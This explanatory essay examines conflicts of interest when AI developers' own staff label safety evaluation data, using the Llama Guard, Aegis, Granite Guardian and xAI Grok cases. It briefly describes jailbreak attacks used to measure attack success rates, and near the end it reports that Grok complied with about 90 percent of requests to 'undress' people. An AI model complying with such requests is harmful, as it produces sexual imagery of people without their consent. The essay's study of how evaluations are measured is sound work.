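# Conflicts of interest when AI developers' own employees label safety evaluation data

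## Safety labels, the people who make them, and what a conflict of interest is

Companies that build AI language models often report how frequently those models produce harmful text. Many of these figures depend on people who read what a model wrote and mark it safe or unsafe. That mark is called a safety label, and it often includes a harm category such as violence or self-harm. Anyone who assigns these labels is a labeler, also called an annotator or rater. Developers train models on some labeled examples and keep others apart as an evaluation set. They use the evaluation set to score a finished model or a safety filter, which is a separate program that screens prompts and responses for harmful content.

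A mistake in an evaluation label changes what people believe about a model, unlike a mistake in a training label, which may make the model itself slightly worse. When the labeler works for the company that made the model, a mistake in the model's favor benefits the employer and perhaps the labeler too. Medicine, law and engineering have long had rules for such situations, known as conflicts of interest.

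### One label from start to finish

Suppose a user asks a chatbot why an ethnic slur is offensive, and the response quotes the slur while explaining its history. The developer's labelling policy, the written categories and rules that labelers must apply, bans "offensive language". *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses a very similar example to show that such a rule doesn't specify whether quoting offensive words for an educational purpose is a violation. Three labelers read the response. Two mark it unsafe because it contains the slur, and one marks it safe because it is educational. The developer needs a single label and takes the majority's, which Oesterling and colleagues describe as the typical practice. If nine other responses in a set of 100 are also marked unsafe, the developer reports an unsafe-response rate of 10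 percent.

Several people other than the labelers affected that figure by choosing the 100 prompts, writing the rule, and deciding that a majority vote would settle disagreements. If one of the two stricter labelers had read the rule more loosely, the rate would have been 9 percent.

These shifts can be large. Oesterling and colleagues had five language models label responses about drugs and weapons from BeaverTails, a widely used public safety dataset, and every pair of models disagreed on 10 to 20 percent of them. Earlier research had found that people disagree about safety more than models do, so the team estimated that 3,000 to 6,000 BeaverTails labels could change if different people redid the labelling. The estimate is rough because it extrapolates from models to people. Still, an unsafe-response rate is hard to interpret without knowing who labelled the responses.

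Wrong labels inflate a model's safety score only when they mark something unsafe as "safe". A safety filter is scored on how often its verdicts match the labels, so any wrong label that matches the filter's verdict inflates its score, whether the label is "safe" or "unsafe".

### Who does the labelling

In-house labelers are employees of the company whose model or filter is being evaluated. Crowdworkers do small paid tasks through an online platform and may never learn which company requested the labels. Other labelers work for a vendor, a firm that recruits and manages labelers for developers. These labelers do not owe the developer an employee's loyalty, but the vendor presumably wants another contract. Developers and researchers can also recruit labelers from affected communities, meaning people who are targets of a kind of harmful content or who know the language and setting in which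 it does harm. A developer can also replace human labelers with an LLM judge, a language model that assigns the labels, and may use its own model for this.

Evaluations also differ in who runs them. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a spectrum of independence: first-party evaluation is done in-house, second-party evaluation by a contractor, and third-party evaluation by someone independent of the developer. Other papers use these terms differently. In *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a second-party audit is done by the other party to a contract, such as a public agency checking for bias in a product it is buying. The paper also notes that some people would call a consultant paid by the audited company "third party", while others would not consider that consultant external at all. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "third-party"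 most loosely, for anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which, read literally, includes a colleague from another department.

The sense in *FLARE-AI* is the most useful one for labels because it is based on the evaluator's tie to the developer. However, it describes the evaluation as a whole and not the individual labeler. A developer that buys labels from a vendor and calculates the score itself has run a first-party evaluation, even though no employee labeled anything. Bringing in outsiders does not necessarily take control away from the developer either. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), frontier companies still control the terms of independent evaluation.

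### What a conflict of interest is

The term "conflict of interest" is fairly recent. Davis and Johnston, in *Conflict of Interest in Four Professions*, date the first court case to use it in roughly its present sense to 1949, and they found no ordinary English dictionary with an entry before 1971. Medical writers took up the problem seriously in the 1980s. In 1993, the political philosopher Dennis Thompson defined a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to have undue influence on professional judgment about a primary one (*Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, *New England Journal of Medicine*). A committee of the US Institute of Medicine drew on this work in 2009 and defined it as circumstances that create a risk of such influence (*Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, National Academies).

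The primary interest is the purpose of the professional activity. In medicine that might be a patient's welfare or the integrity of research; in safety labelling it is an accurate judgment under the policy. Secondary interests include money, advancement, recognition and favors to friends or colleagues. An in-house labeler may have a salary, shares and hopes of promotion, and may eat lunch every day with the people who built the model. None of these is wrong in itself. Rules tend to concentrate on money because it is easier to measure and regulate, but the committee said explicitly that money is not necessarily more corrupting than the other interests. It also noted research suggesting that small gifts can sway decisions and that people can be swayed without knowing it.

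People most often misunderstand the conflict of interest itself, which is a risk that exists whether or not anyone gives in to it. The committee explained that a finding of conflict is a judgment about the circumstances, not the person's character. Davis and Johnston explain that every lawyer meets conflicts from time to time, and that the profession censures only those who take on the client without dealing with the conflict properly. Pointing out that a company's employees labelled its test set therefore does not accuse anyone of misconduct.

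The philosopher Michael Davis, in *Commentary on "Boundary Between Professional Engineering Society and State Licensing Board"*, says a conflict of interest exists when a person who is supposed to exercise judgment on behalf of another has some special connection, commitment or interest that makes correct judgment less likely. Under this definition, it matters whom a labeler is judging for. If a developer wants an honest internal test, the labeler is judging for the employer, and accurate labels serve the employer best. Once the developer publishes the score, customers and regulators rely on the same judgment. Davis allows a client to accept a conflict by informed consent, since avoiding a trivial one can be more trouble than it is worth. But it would be hard to justify letting the employer consent for the readers of a published score, who may not know who assigned the labels.

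Morreim's encyclopedia entry *Conflict of Interest* describes nurses whose duty to follow their institution's rules clashes with their view of what is best for the patient. This is a conflict of obligation, between two duties. It becomes a conflict of interest when the nurse could be personally harmed for siding with the patient, for example by being dismissed. A labeler is in much the same position if a label of "unsafe" would delay a product and annoy a manager.

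Scholars have not settled on one definition of a conflict of interest, and Schwab (2019), in *Defining Conflicts of Interest in Terms of Judgment*, calls a clear one elusive. One disagreement is about appearances. Thompson (2009), in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, objects to rules against "even the appearance" of a conflict, because every conflict depends on how things look to people who cannot inspect the decision maker's motives. On this view, separating "actual" from "perceived" conflicts wrongly suggests that there is no conflict until somebody yields to the interest. Davis keeps the distinction but draws it differently. More information can dispel a mere appearance, whereas an actual conflict calls for giving up the interest, withdrawing or obtaining consent. Davis's version is useful for safety labels. If readers wrongly assume that staff labelled a test set, the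 developer can correct them by naming the outsiders who did. If staff did label it, naming them is honest but does not remove the conflict.

Thompson also rates the severity of a conflict by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do. One factor is how much discretion the person has, so a lab technician's conflict is generally less severe than a principal investigator's. For safety labels, this suggests that an employee who writes the labeling policy or breaks ties may be a greater concern than one who marks items "safe" or "unsafe" under a detailed policy, because the first has more room to favor the company. Thompson adds that review by others makes a conflict less serious only when the reviewers are genuinely independent and effective, and it is not obvious that a second employee checking the first would be.

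A developer could argue that people should judge its labels by their quality, regardless of who employs the labelers. This argument is stronger for labels than for prescriptions because outsiders can relabel the same responses and compare the results, but only if the developer releases the responses and the policy. When doctors made the same argument, the Institute of Medicine committee answered that people affected by a decision usually cannot judge its quality, and that those who can may be too late to prevent the damage.

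### Three things that are not conflicts of interest

Labels can be wrong, or differ between labelers, for reasons unrelated to anyone's stake in the result. One reason is positionality, the effect of a person's social position and experience on what that person notices and counts as harm. A labeler who grew up hearing a regional insult flags it in a response, while a colleague from elsewhere misses it, and neither gains from the difference. Another reason is random error, as when a tired labeler clicks "safe" instead of "unsafe" and an hour later does the reverse. Davis, in *Commentary on "Taking a Position of Influence"*, separates failures of competence from failures of independence, in which pressures or loyalties make a capable person less likely to do a good job. The tired labeler's slip is a failure of competence.

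People most often hear the mention of a conflict of interest as a charge of dishonesty. A dishonest labeler sees that a response breaks the policy and marks it safe anyway to please the boss. When the secondary interest has actually distorted a decision, Thompson treats the case as a different kind of offense, which may amount to negligence, scientific misconduct or bribery. The review essay *Conflicts of Interest and Self-Dealing in the Professions* (2004) quotes a similar point from Davis, that the offer of a bribe can create a conflict of interest, but a bribe generally creates something more serious.

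A conflict of interest can bias people's judgment without making them lie deliberately. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) found that affiliation with an interested party shifted people's private judgments as well as their public statements, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. The participants seem to have believed their own biased assessments. A labeler could favor their employer just as sincerely.

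A conflict of interest also doesn't determine which way a labeler will be biased. Davis warns that a person who knows about the temptation may "bend over backward to be fair" and overcorrect. An employee worried about seeming lenient toward the company's model might flag too much. A conflict is therefore a reason to check the labels, but knowing about it doesn't replace checking them.

### Why labelers disagree, and where an employer fits

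Oesterling and colleagues sort disagreement between labelers into three sources, each with its own remedy. To look for these sources, they fitted a simple model to each rater's labels in DICES, a set of chatbot conversations that many people had rated for safety.

In an operational failure, labelers misunderstand the task or do it badly. For example, some DICES raters marked a conversation unsafe because the user had written something harmful, although their job was to judge the model's response. The remedy is better training and quality control.

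Policy ambiguity means that a policy's wording allows more than one reading. When a user made a problematic statement and the model changed the subject, the safety experts who supplied the reference labels called the response safe. Some raters called it unsafe because the model had neither refused nor corrected the user. Oesterling and colleagues think these raters had a point, since the policy did not settle whether changing the subject is good enough. In cases like this, the developer needs to clarify the policy.

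Value pluralism means that people hold different views about what is harmful. In one conversation a user insisted that the Earth is flat, and the model responded warmly about the wonders of nature and asked about Mount Everest. Millennial raters judged the change of subject unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Training will not remove a difference like that, so the paper recommends deliberation about how to accommodate the various perspectives. It concedes that ambiguity and pluralism are often hard to distinguish, because clarifying a vague rule usually means choosing whose values to follow.

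This scheme has no separate category for an employer's influence, which could contribute to any of the three. A company that rushes its labelers will get more operational failures. Influence enters most easily through an ambiguous policy, because a labeler with a reason to prefer "safe" can choose that reading in good faith, and the company that benefits may also have written the policy. Pluralism is the hardest to distinguish from a conflict of interest. People who choose to work for an AI company may sincerely worry less about some harms than other people do, and would still worry less if they left. Their labels could be exactly the same as those produced by a conflict of interest, even though they reflect a sincere point of view.

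There is a more basic difficulty. The scheme sorts disagreements, and an influence that acts on every labeler alike may produce none.

### Agreement and the shared lean

Researchers commonly check labels by measuring how well labelers agree. Raw agreement is misleading when most responses are safe, because two people who mark nearly everything safe will agree most of the time without reading a word. Kappa, a measure that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced, corrects for this:

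κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, the share of responses to which the two labelers gave the same label, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each labeler uses each label. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it equals the level expected by chance.

Suppose two employees label the same 100 responses from their company's model.

| | Employee B: unsafe | Employee B: safe | Total |
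|---|---|---|---|
| Employee A: unsafe | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Employee A: safe | 2 | 88 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They give the same label to 8 + 88 = 96 responses, so pₒ is 0.96. Each flags 10 percent as unsafe, so by chance they would both say "unsafe" 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01 of the time and both say "safe" 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 of the time, which makes pₑ 0.82. Kappa is (0.96 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.14 / 0.18, or about 0.78. Many researchers would call that good agreement, and the company could report an unsafe-response rate of 10 percent with some confidence.

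Suppose that independent labelers, applying the same policy, would have flagged 20 of the 100 responses, including every one that either employee flagged. The employees' rate is half the outsiders' rate, yet their kappa is still 0.78. The table doesn't show this gap because it compares the employees only with each other. In the extreme case, two employees who marked all 100 responses safe would agree on every one. A lean is a group's consistent tendency to err in one direction, whereas random errors scatter in both. Hiring ten more employees with the same lean would smooth out the random errors but would not recover the responses that the group fails to flag.

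The gap shows up only when someone from outside the group labels the same responses. Employee A and the outsiders, who flagged 20 responses, agree on 10 unsafe responses and 80 safe ones, so observed agreement falls to 0.90, chance agreement is 0.74, and kappa drops to about 0.62. The lower kappa does not show who is right. The outsiders may have read the policy too strictly, or the employees may have picked up a lenient reading in a training session that had nothing to do with the company's interests. To find out, someone has to reread the ten responses that the outsiders flagged and employee A did not, and compare them with the policy.

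## Test sets labelled by the developer's own staff: Llama Guard and Aegis

In December 2023 Meta released Llama Guard, a safety filter that classifies a prompt or response as "safe" or "unsafe" and gives the harm category if it is unsafe. Its developers stated that Meta's own staff had labelled the test set, and they published rival filters' scores on the same examples. This makes Llama Guard a useful historical case, though Meta has since released several successors.

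Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) built the dataset for *Llama Guard* from the opening prompts of conversations that Anthropic had collected from crowdworkers. They discarded the rest of each conversation and generated new responses with an internal version of Meta's Llama model. Some responses cooperated with the request and others refused. Meta's "expert, in-house red team", a group that attacks the company's models to find their failures, then labelled each prompt and each response as safe or unsafe and assigned each a harm category. The team followed Meta's own labelling policy, which had six categories of harm. Of the 13,997 labelled pairs, a random three quarters were used for training and the remaining quarter, about 3,500 pairs, became the test set.

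The people who labelled Llama Guard's training data also labelled its test data. Inan and colleagues do not report how many labellers there were or how often they agreed.

### How to read the scores

Llama Guard also produces a score between 0 and 1, the probability it assigns to "unsafe". Whoever uses the filter chooses how high the score must be before the filter flags a text. Two quantities describe the result:

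precision = flagged texts that labelers marked unsafe / all flagged texts

recall = flagged texts that labelers marked unsafe / all texts that labelers marked unsafe

With a lower threshold, the filter catches more unsafe texts, which raises recall, but it usually flags more safe ones too, which lowers precision. Plotting precision against recall at every threshold gives the precision-recall curve. The area under this curve, or AUPRC, summarizes the filter's performance across all thresholds. It equals 1 when the filter scores every unsafe text above every safe one.

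Suppose a filter gives five prompts the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, and the labelers marked the first, second and fourth unsafe. A common way to estimate the area is to go down the list and average the precision at each unsafe prompt. Here the precisions are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, which average about 0.92. If the labelers had also marked the third prompt unsafe, the same scores would earn the filter a perfect 1.

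Inan and colleagues compared Llama Guard with OpenAI's moderation API and with Perspective, a Google tool built for online comments. These are the AUPRC scores for prompts:

| Filter | Meta's test set | OpenAI's test set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.945 | 0.847 | 0.626 |
| OpenAI's API | 0.764 | 0.856 | 0.588 |
| Perspective | 0.728 | 0.787 | 0.532 |

Scores are comparable only within a column, because AUPRC depends on how common unsafe texts are in the test set. Meta's red team marked 48 percent of its prompts unsafe, so a filter that assigned scores at random would get roughly 0.48 there. Llama Guard led OpenAI's API by 0.181 on Meta's set and trailed it by 0.009 on OpenAI's. On ToxicChat, a public set of real user conversations that none of the three had trained on, Llama Guard led by 0.038. It is competitive on the test sets from outside Meta, but its large lead appears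 only on the one that Meta's staff labelled.

### Three explanations for the home advantage

One explanation is that Meta's labellers followed Meta's policy and Llama Guard learned that policy, while the other filters learned different ones. Inan and colleagues themselves warn that a test set is aligned with its own taxonomy, and that two policies can differ on what counts as a violation even when their categories match.

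Their breakdown by category supports this explanation. OpenAI's API and Perspective had no category for drugs or illegal weapons. OpenAI's API scored 0.035 on weapons prompts and 0.085 on drug prompts, compared with about 0.02 and 0.07 for random scores. Llama Guard scored 0.798 and 0.944. The gap was much smaller on violence and hate, which all three filters cover in some form. There, Llama Guard scored 0.857 and OpenAI's API scored 0.666. OpenAI's API also seems to have a narrower scope, since Meta's labelers had marked 87 percent of the prompts it flagged as unsafe, but it flagged only a quarter of all the prompts they had marked unsafe.

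However, OpenAI's API has a category for sexual content and still scored only 0.231 on Meta's sexual prompts, against 0.692 for Llama Guard. Either the two companies define prohibited sexual content very differently, or something besides their policies contributed to the gap.

A second possibility is that Llama Guard learned the habits of particular labellers. If the red team tended to excuse dark jokes, or to flag any mention of a knife, a filter trained on 10,500 of its labels could pick up that tendency and score better for it on a test set labelled by the same team. GPT-4 provides a rough check because it had not trained on the red team's labels. Inan and colleagues prompted it in a similar way to Llama Guard, presumably with Meta's categories. On Meta's prompts, GPT-4 had an F1 score, which balances precision and recall at one fixed threshold, of 0.816, against 0.872 for Llama Guard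 and 0.389 for OpenAI's API. GPT-4 thus closed most of the gap between the API and Llama Guard without any training on Meta's labels. But it was also a far more capable model than the filter behind the API, so Meta's categories may not explain all of the improvement.

The remaining explanation is self-interest. The red team labelled the data before Llama Guard had trained on it, so nobody could have changed a label to match the finished filter's verdict. Labellers who wanted the filter to score well could still have helped by being consistent and following the policy closely, but a conscientious labeller with no stake would do the same. They also had little reason to be lenient toward the Llama responses, since the paper does not report a safety score for Llama, and they marked 53 percent of those responses unsafe.

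Nothing in the case suggests that employment distorted the labels, and the policy mismatch is the best-supported explanation for the difference in scores. But on Meta's test set the policy matched, the labellers had also labelled the training data, and they worked for Meta. None of this was true of the other two sets, so comparing the scores cannot separate these three possible causes.

Outside labelers could distinguish between these explanations by applying Meta's policy to the same 3,500 pairs. If Llama Guard's lead stayed about the same, the policy would be the likely cause. If it shrank, either the red team's habits or its interests could be responsible. Meta never released the data, so nobody outside the company can run this test.

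### Aegis and the close-knit labelling team

NVIDIA published much more about the people who labelled Aegis, its dataset for training and testing safety filters. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024) report in *AEGIS* that there were 12 labellers, all living in the United States, four with backgrounds in engineering and eight in creative writing. At least three of them labelled each conversation, using software that hid the others' answers, and they agreed about 74 percent of the time.

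Neither the Aegis paper nor its successor states who employed the annotators. The 2024 paper describes people who joined "on a volunteer basis" and signed an acknowledgement tied to "the organization's" code of conduct. The follow-up, *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), calls them "paid professional annotators". These details could fit either NVIDIA employees or contractors working under NVIDIA's rules, so Aegis is not a confirmed case of in-house labelling.

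The research team worked closely with the labelers, staying in contact throughout "to provide immediate feedback". Two or three times a week, the project leads rechecked at least 15% of the items that three people had completed, and sent each labeler corrections with explanations. Between batches, the labelers spent a full working day correcting their own work. They also attended mandatory group training every two weeks, which often covered common discrepancies.

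All of this is sensible quality control, and it should reduce the operational failures that Oesterling and colleagues found in the DICES conversations. It can also spread the filter builders' biases to the labelers. If the builders keep telling labelers which calls were wrong, the labelers will come to agree with them and with one another, and the agreement rate will rise even if the builders misread the policy. The follow-up paper acknowledges that labelers' personal views and cultural backgrounds may influence their judgments, but its limitations section does not mention their ties to NVIDIA.

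Labelers could mark an unclear conversation "Needs Caution", and the developer's research team, not the labelers, later decided whether that label counted as safe or unsafe. In the first Aegis test set of 1,199 conversations, the labelers marked 639 unsafe, 412 safe and 148 "Needs Caution". The unsafe share is 53 percent if "Needs Caution" counts as safe and 66 percent if it counts as unsafe.

NVIDIA's results help explain what a filter gains from training on its own developer's labels. One of NVIDIA's filters was Llama Guard, trained further on Aegis data. On NVIDIA's test set, the retrained version had an F1 of 0.85, up from 0.62 for the original, but AUPRC rose only from 0.930 to 0.941. The original already ranked the conversations from safest to most dangerous almost as well as the retrained version did, so retraining mostly moved its cutoff between safe and unsafe closer to NVIDIA's.

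The 2025 paper contains a broader comparison. It includes WildGuard, a competing filter, and Llama Guard 3, one of Meta's later versions. The figures are F1 scores for prompts:

| Filter | OpenAI's test set | WildGuard's test set | NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | 0.789 | 0.121 | 0.378 |
| WildGuard | 0.721 | 0.889 | 0.819 |
| NVIDIA's filter | 0.770 | 0.821 | 0.868 |
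| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.788 | 0.768 | 0.773 |

Each of the first three filters beats the others on its own developer's test set, although OpenAI's lead over Llama Guard 3 is tiny and another version of NVIDIA's filter beat both on OpenAI's set with 0.810. Llama Guard 3 has no test set of its own here, and its scores barely vary. WildGuard's row is the most informative because, according to Ghosh and colleagues, its training set has no human labels and GPT-4 generated 85 percent of it. A filter can evidently have a strong advantage on its developer's test set even when no employee labelled its training data.

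In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) combined 32,460 conversations from nine safety datasets and relabelled them under a single policy. Three language models assigned the labels when they all agreed, and annotators from a data-service company decided the other 12,327 cases. The version of Llama Guard 3 that Meta released matched 70 percent of the safe-or-unsafe labels. After training on part of the relabelled data, it matched 88 percent of the labels in the rest. Meta's staff had no part in the labelling, so the company's interests cannot explain the improvement.

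Mo and colleagues also tested the retrained filter on conversations from two sources left out of training. These were labelled by the same process under the same policy, but F1 fell from 90 to 66 percent. Some of that drop may only reflect a smaller share of unsafe conversations, since accuracy fell only from 88 to 85 percent. Still, the result suggests that a filter also has an advantage on its developer's test set when its training data came from the same sources. Llama Guard had this advantage too, because its training and test prompts came from the same Anthropic collection.

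### An outside firm, and what newer documents disclose

IBM instead used labelers from an outside firm for Granite Guardian, a family of filters it released in 2024. In *Granite Guardian*, Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024) name the firm, DataForce, and list the gender, education, ethnicity and home state of 18 of the labelers, with ages for most. Three people labelled each example independently. Their agreement varied by category, from 0.67 for jailbreaking (attempts to manipulate an AI system into harmful behavior) in responses, to 0.89 for unethical behavior in prompts.

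This arrangement removes an employee's loyalty and hopes of promotion, but IBM still had influence because it wrote the guidelines and chose the examples. In a later round, it sent DataForce 1,000 cases that were hardest for an early version of the filter to classify. The more important difference from Llama Guard may be that IBM used the labels for training and took its headline scores from public benchmarks. Bias among the DataForce labelers could have made the filter worse, but it would not have changed the benchmark answers the filter was scored against.

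In 2023 Meta specified that its human labellers were its own red team, but more recent documents from developers often identify the labellers only in general terms. Llama Guard 3 inherited the original Llama Guard's English data, according to the model card on Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* page, and Meta added further human and synthetic data. For Llama Guard 4, released in 2025, the card reproduced on DeepInfra's *Llama Guard 4 12B* page mentions multilingual data from "expert human annotators". NVIDIA's copy of the card gives results on an "in-house test set", and the data disclosure on NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* page lists the training data's labelling method as "Human".

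Other companies use similar shorthand. In October 2025 OpenAI released filters that apply whatever policy a user gives them. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes an internal test in which an answer counts as correct only if it matches the "golden set labels" for every policy at once. The word "golden" indicates that OpenAI trusts the labels but doesn't identify who made them. NVIDIA's *nemotron content safety reasoning 4b* page lists the collection method for the main safety dataset as "Hybrid: Human, Automated".

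Readers can't tell from these phrases who paid the labelers. Mo and colleagues disclose more. They describe a core team of 20 to 30 long-term annotators, their education and the checks on their work, but identify the employer only as a well-known data-service company. Each document could include one more sentence stating whether the labelers were employees, vendor staff or crowdworkers, and whether they had also labelled the training data.

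### When the choice of evaluator changes the result

Once a company releases a filter, the company's labels influence other people's research. Researchers who attack models to test their defenses usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a harmful response, and they often use a filter to classify responses as harmful. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 such papers in *What Counts as Attack Success?* and found that only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Thirty-nine used an existing classifier, most often a version of Llama Guard, and 13 used human annotation. A judgment that Meta's red team made in 2023 may therefore still affect the results of researchers who have never seen its labels.

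Wan and colleagues then tested how much the choice of evaluator matters. They used two attacks to make 520 harmful requests to two of Meta's models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, which produced 2,080 responses. Eight evaluators judged the same responses: a search for refusal phrases, three classifiers, and GPT-4o with four different sets of instructions. One of the attacks adds a computer-generated string of characters to the request. The first author labelled all 1,040 responses to that attack by hand, without seeing the evaluators' verdicts.

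By the author's labels, this attack succeeded 4.2 percent of the time against Llama 2 and 5.0 percent against Llama 3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evaluators' labels gave success rates from 1.9 to 7.7 percent. Their agreement with the author's labels, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.21 for OpenAI's moderation tool to 0.81 for GPT-4o with written criteria and a yes-or-no answer.

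Two evaluators even disagreed about which model was more robust:

| Evaluator | Attack success, Llama 2 | Attack success, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Author's labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% |

A researcher using the HarmBench classifier could conclude that Llama 3 was safer, although the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A researcher using OpenAI's tool would conclude that Llama 3 was less safe, and that difference was significant. The results differed because the HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama 3, mostly requests for fake news or fake reviews, while OpenAI's tool flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that the author had not counted as successful attacks. Of these, 32 appeared to be refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons.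 The tool was given only the response, so it could flag a refusal for mentioning a bomb.

The experiment also includes a small test of corporate favoritism, since it used Meta's Llama Guard 3 to judge Meta models. The filter was stricter than the author who labeled the responses by hand. It missed only three of the attacks that the author had counted as successful, and it flagged 20 responses that the author had not. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that a single author's labels are only one point of reference, but these results show no sign that the filter favored Meta's models.

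The greater conflict-of-interest concern is that a developer could choose the evaluator or cutoff that favors its model, even if no labeler made a biased judgment. When GPT-4o rated harm from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 and above gave a success rate of 4.6 percent, while counting only 5s gave 1.3 percent. Both cutoffs are defensible, so a developer could try both and report the more flattering result.

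### Why developers use their own staff

Developers have good reasons to label in-house, and expertise is probably the best of them. Wan and colleagues noticed during their own labelling that someone with programming experience can tell whether malicious code would work but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country. A company's red team knows how attacks work and has probably seen thousands of them. That justifies hiring experts, but they need not be employees. Meta brought in outside contractors to attack Llama Guard before releasing it.

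Some material is also risky to send to outside labellers. A response might contain working instructions for a weapon or come from a model that the company has not announced, and every extra recipient increases the chance of a leak. This is a reasonable argument for having staff label responses from an unreleased model, such as the internal version of Llama that Meta used, but a weak one for having them label prompts that anyone can download, which both Meta and NVIDIA relied on.

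Labelers spend their days reading about abuse, suicide and violence, and an employer can look after staff it knows. The Aegis labelers volunteered, were told about support, and met regularly one-to-one to discuss whether they could continue. A vendor can offer similar care if the developer pays for it, but the developer has less direct control over what happens at another firm. IBM reports that DataForce pays its labelers a living wage.

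In-house teams also settle questions quickly. When two labelers disagree about a rule, they can ask the person who wrote it and get an answer the same day, whereas a vendor may need new written instructions. This helps when a policy is still changing, but labelers can also pick up the developer's preferences from these conversations.

A company can hold its employees accountable for their labels. It knows who assigned each one, can retrain someone who makes repeated mistakes, and can discipline someone who leaks data or labels examples without reading them. An anonymous crowdworker is harder to trace. But employees answer to the company, not to the customers and regulators who rely on its published score.

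These arguments are stronger for training data and internal tests than for a score the developer publishes to persuade others. A developer can keep most of the benefits by having its staff label most of the data and paying outsiders to relabel a sample of the test set, hiding the company's name from them where possible.

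## Pay, instructions and launch pressure: employees at xAI and OpenAI

Meta disclosed that its red team labelled Llama Guard's test set, but not what the team members earned, whether they held shares or what results their managers hoped for. Leaked documents, job advertisements and company statements give more detail about working conditions at xAI and OpenAI.

An employer can influence how its employees label data through salary, promotion and shares. It can also do so through the labelling instructions it writes and through the employment contract, which determines how easily it can dismiss someone and what that person may say afterwards. Employees also grow loyal to their colleagues, and many join a company because they already share its beliefs.

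### The instructions to xAI's tutors

xAI, the Elon Musk company that makes the chatbot Grok, employs many of its labelers directly and calls them "AI tutors". Most of the tutor jobs it was advertising in February 2025 were full-time and remote but lasted only six months, and paid $35 to $65 an hour, according to Erin Davis (2025), in *Elon Musk’s xAI Is Reportedly Set to Hire Thousands of ‘AI Tutors’*.

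That month, Business Insider described the internal documents that xAI used to train new tutors. Tutors had to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture", according to a summary by the AI accountability researcher Aaron Snoswell in *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?* xAI also told reviewers to challenge Grok's responses on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics, according to Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok*. Other rules were more even-handed. Grok was not supposed to "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias", or to claim that both sides of a debate had merit when they did not.

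The rule about both sides leaves the most to a tutor's judgment. If Grok responds that there are good arguments for and against raising the minimum wage, the tutor has to decide whether both sides have merit, and the rule doesn't settle that. But the tutor knows that the company's owner often complains about "woke" AI, and that the job ends in a few months. That knowledge can influence the label even if nobody gives an order.

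The tutors' work was mainly for training. Snoswell places the instructions in fine-tuning, the stage at which a developer adjusts a model using feedback on its responses. How much the tutors affected Grok's politics is also hard to tell. The New York Times put questions from an ideology survey to successive versions of Grok, and FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025) quotes the results. By July 11, 2025, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, although instructions about "woke ideology" might be expected to move those answers to the right. xAI was also changing Grok's system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation, so the tutors'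 labels were only one of several influences.

A tutor who follows such instructions when labeling training data is judging on behalf of xAI, which can decide what sort of chatbot it wants. A label that follows the policy is therefore accurate, even if the policy is slanted. This would become a problem if xAI used the same policy to label an evaluation set and published a score for political neutrality. Readers would think the score measured neutrality, when it measured how well Grok followed xAI's instructions. Independent labelers wouldn't fix this, because they would apply the same policy.

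### Rules on sexual content, and the layoffs

xAI also changed its rules on which material people should label at all. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation based partly on interviews with former employees, report that the company originally advised several teams to skip sexual and other sensitive material, so that Grok would not learn to produce it. In spring 2025, xAI asked members of the team that oversees the tutors to sign a waiver acknowledging that the work would expose them to disturbing content. By the summer the rule had changed, and one person working on Grok's image generator was told that labelling AI-generated nudes was fine.

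During the same period, Musk was promoting a new measure of success, "user active seconds", which tracked how long people spent talking to Grok. Some employees took the waiver as a sign that xAI was now willing to produce whatever would attract users. Musk and xAI did not respond to the newspaper's questions.

For an evaluation set, a rule to skip sensitive material would be more misleading than a few wrong labels. Suppose 50 of 1,000 responses are sexual, and 40 of those break the policy, along with 19 of the other 950. The true unsafe-response rate is 5.9 percent. If labelers skip the sexual responses, the measured rate falls to 19 in 950, or 2 percent, even though every label they assign is correct. A developer could adopt the rule for a good reason, such as sparing its staff distress, and still get a score that makes its model look safer than it is.

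Dropping the rule does not guarantee that anyone acts on what labelers see. Starting in spring 2025, the person working on the image generator often saw requests to "undress" someone, and estimated that Grok complied with about 90 percent of them. The public scandal over such images came around the following New Year.

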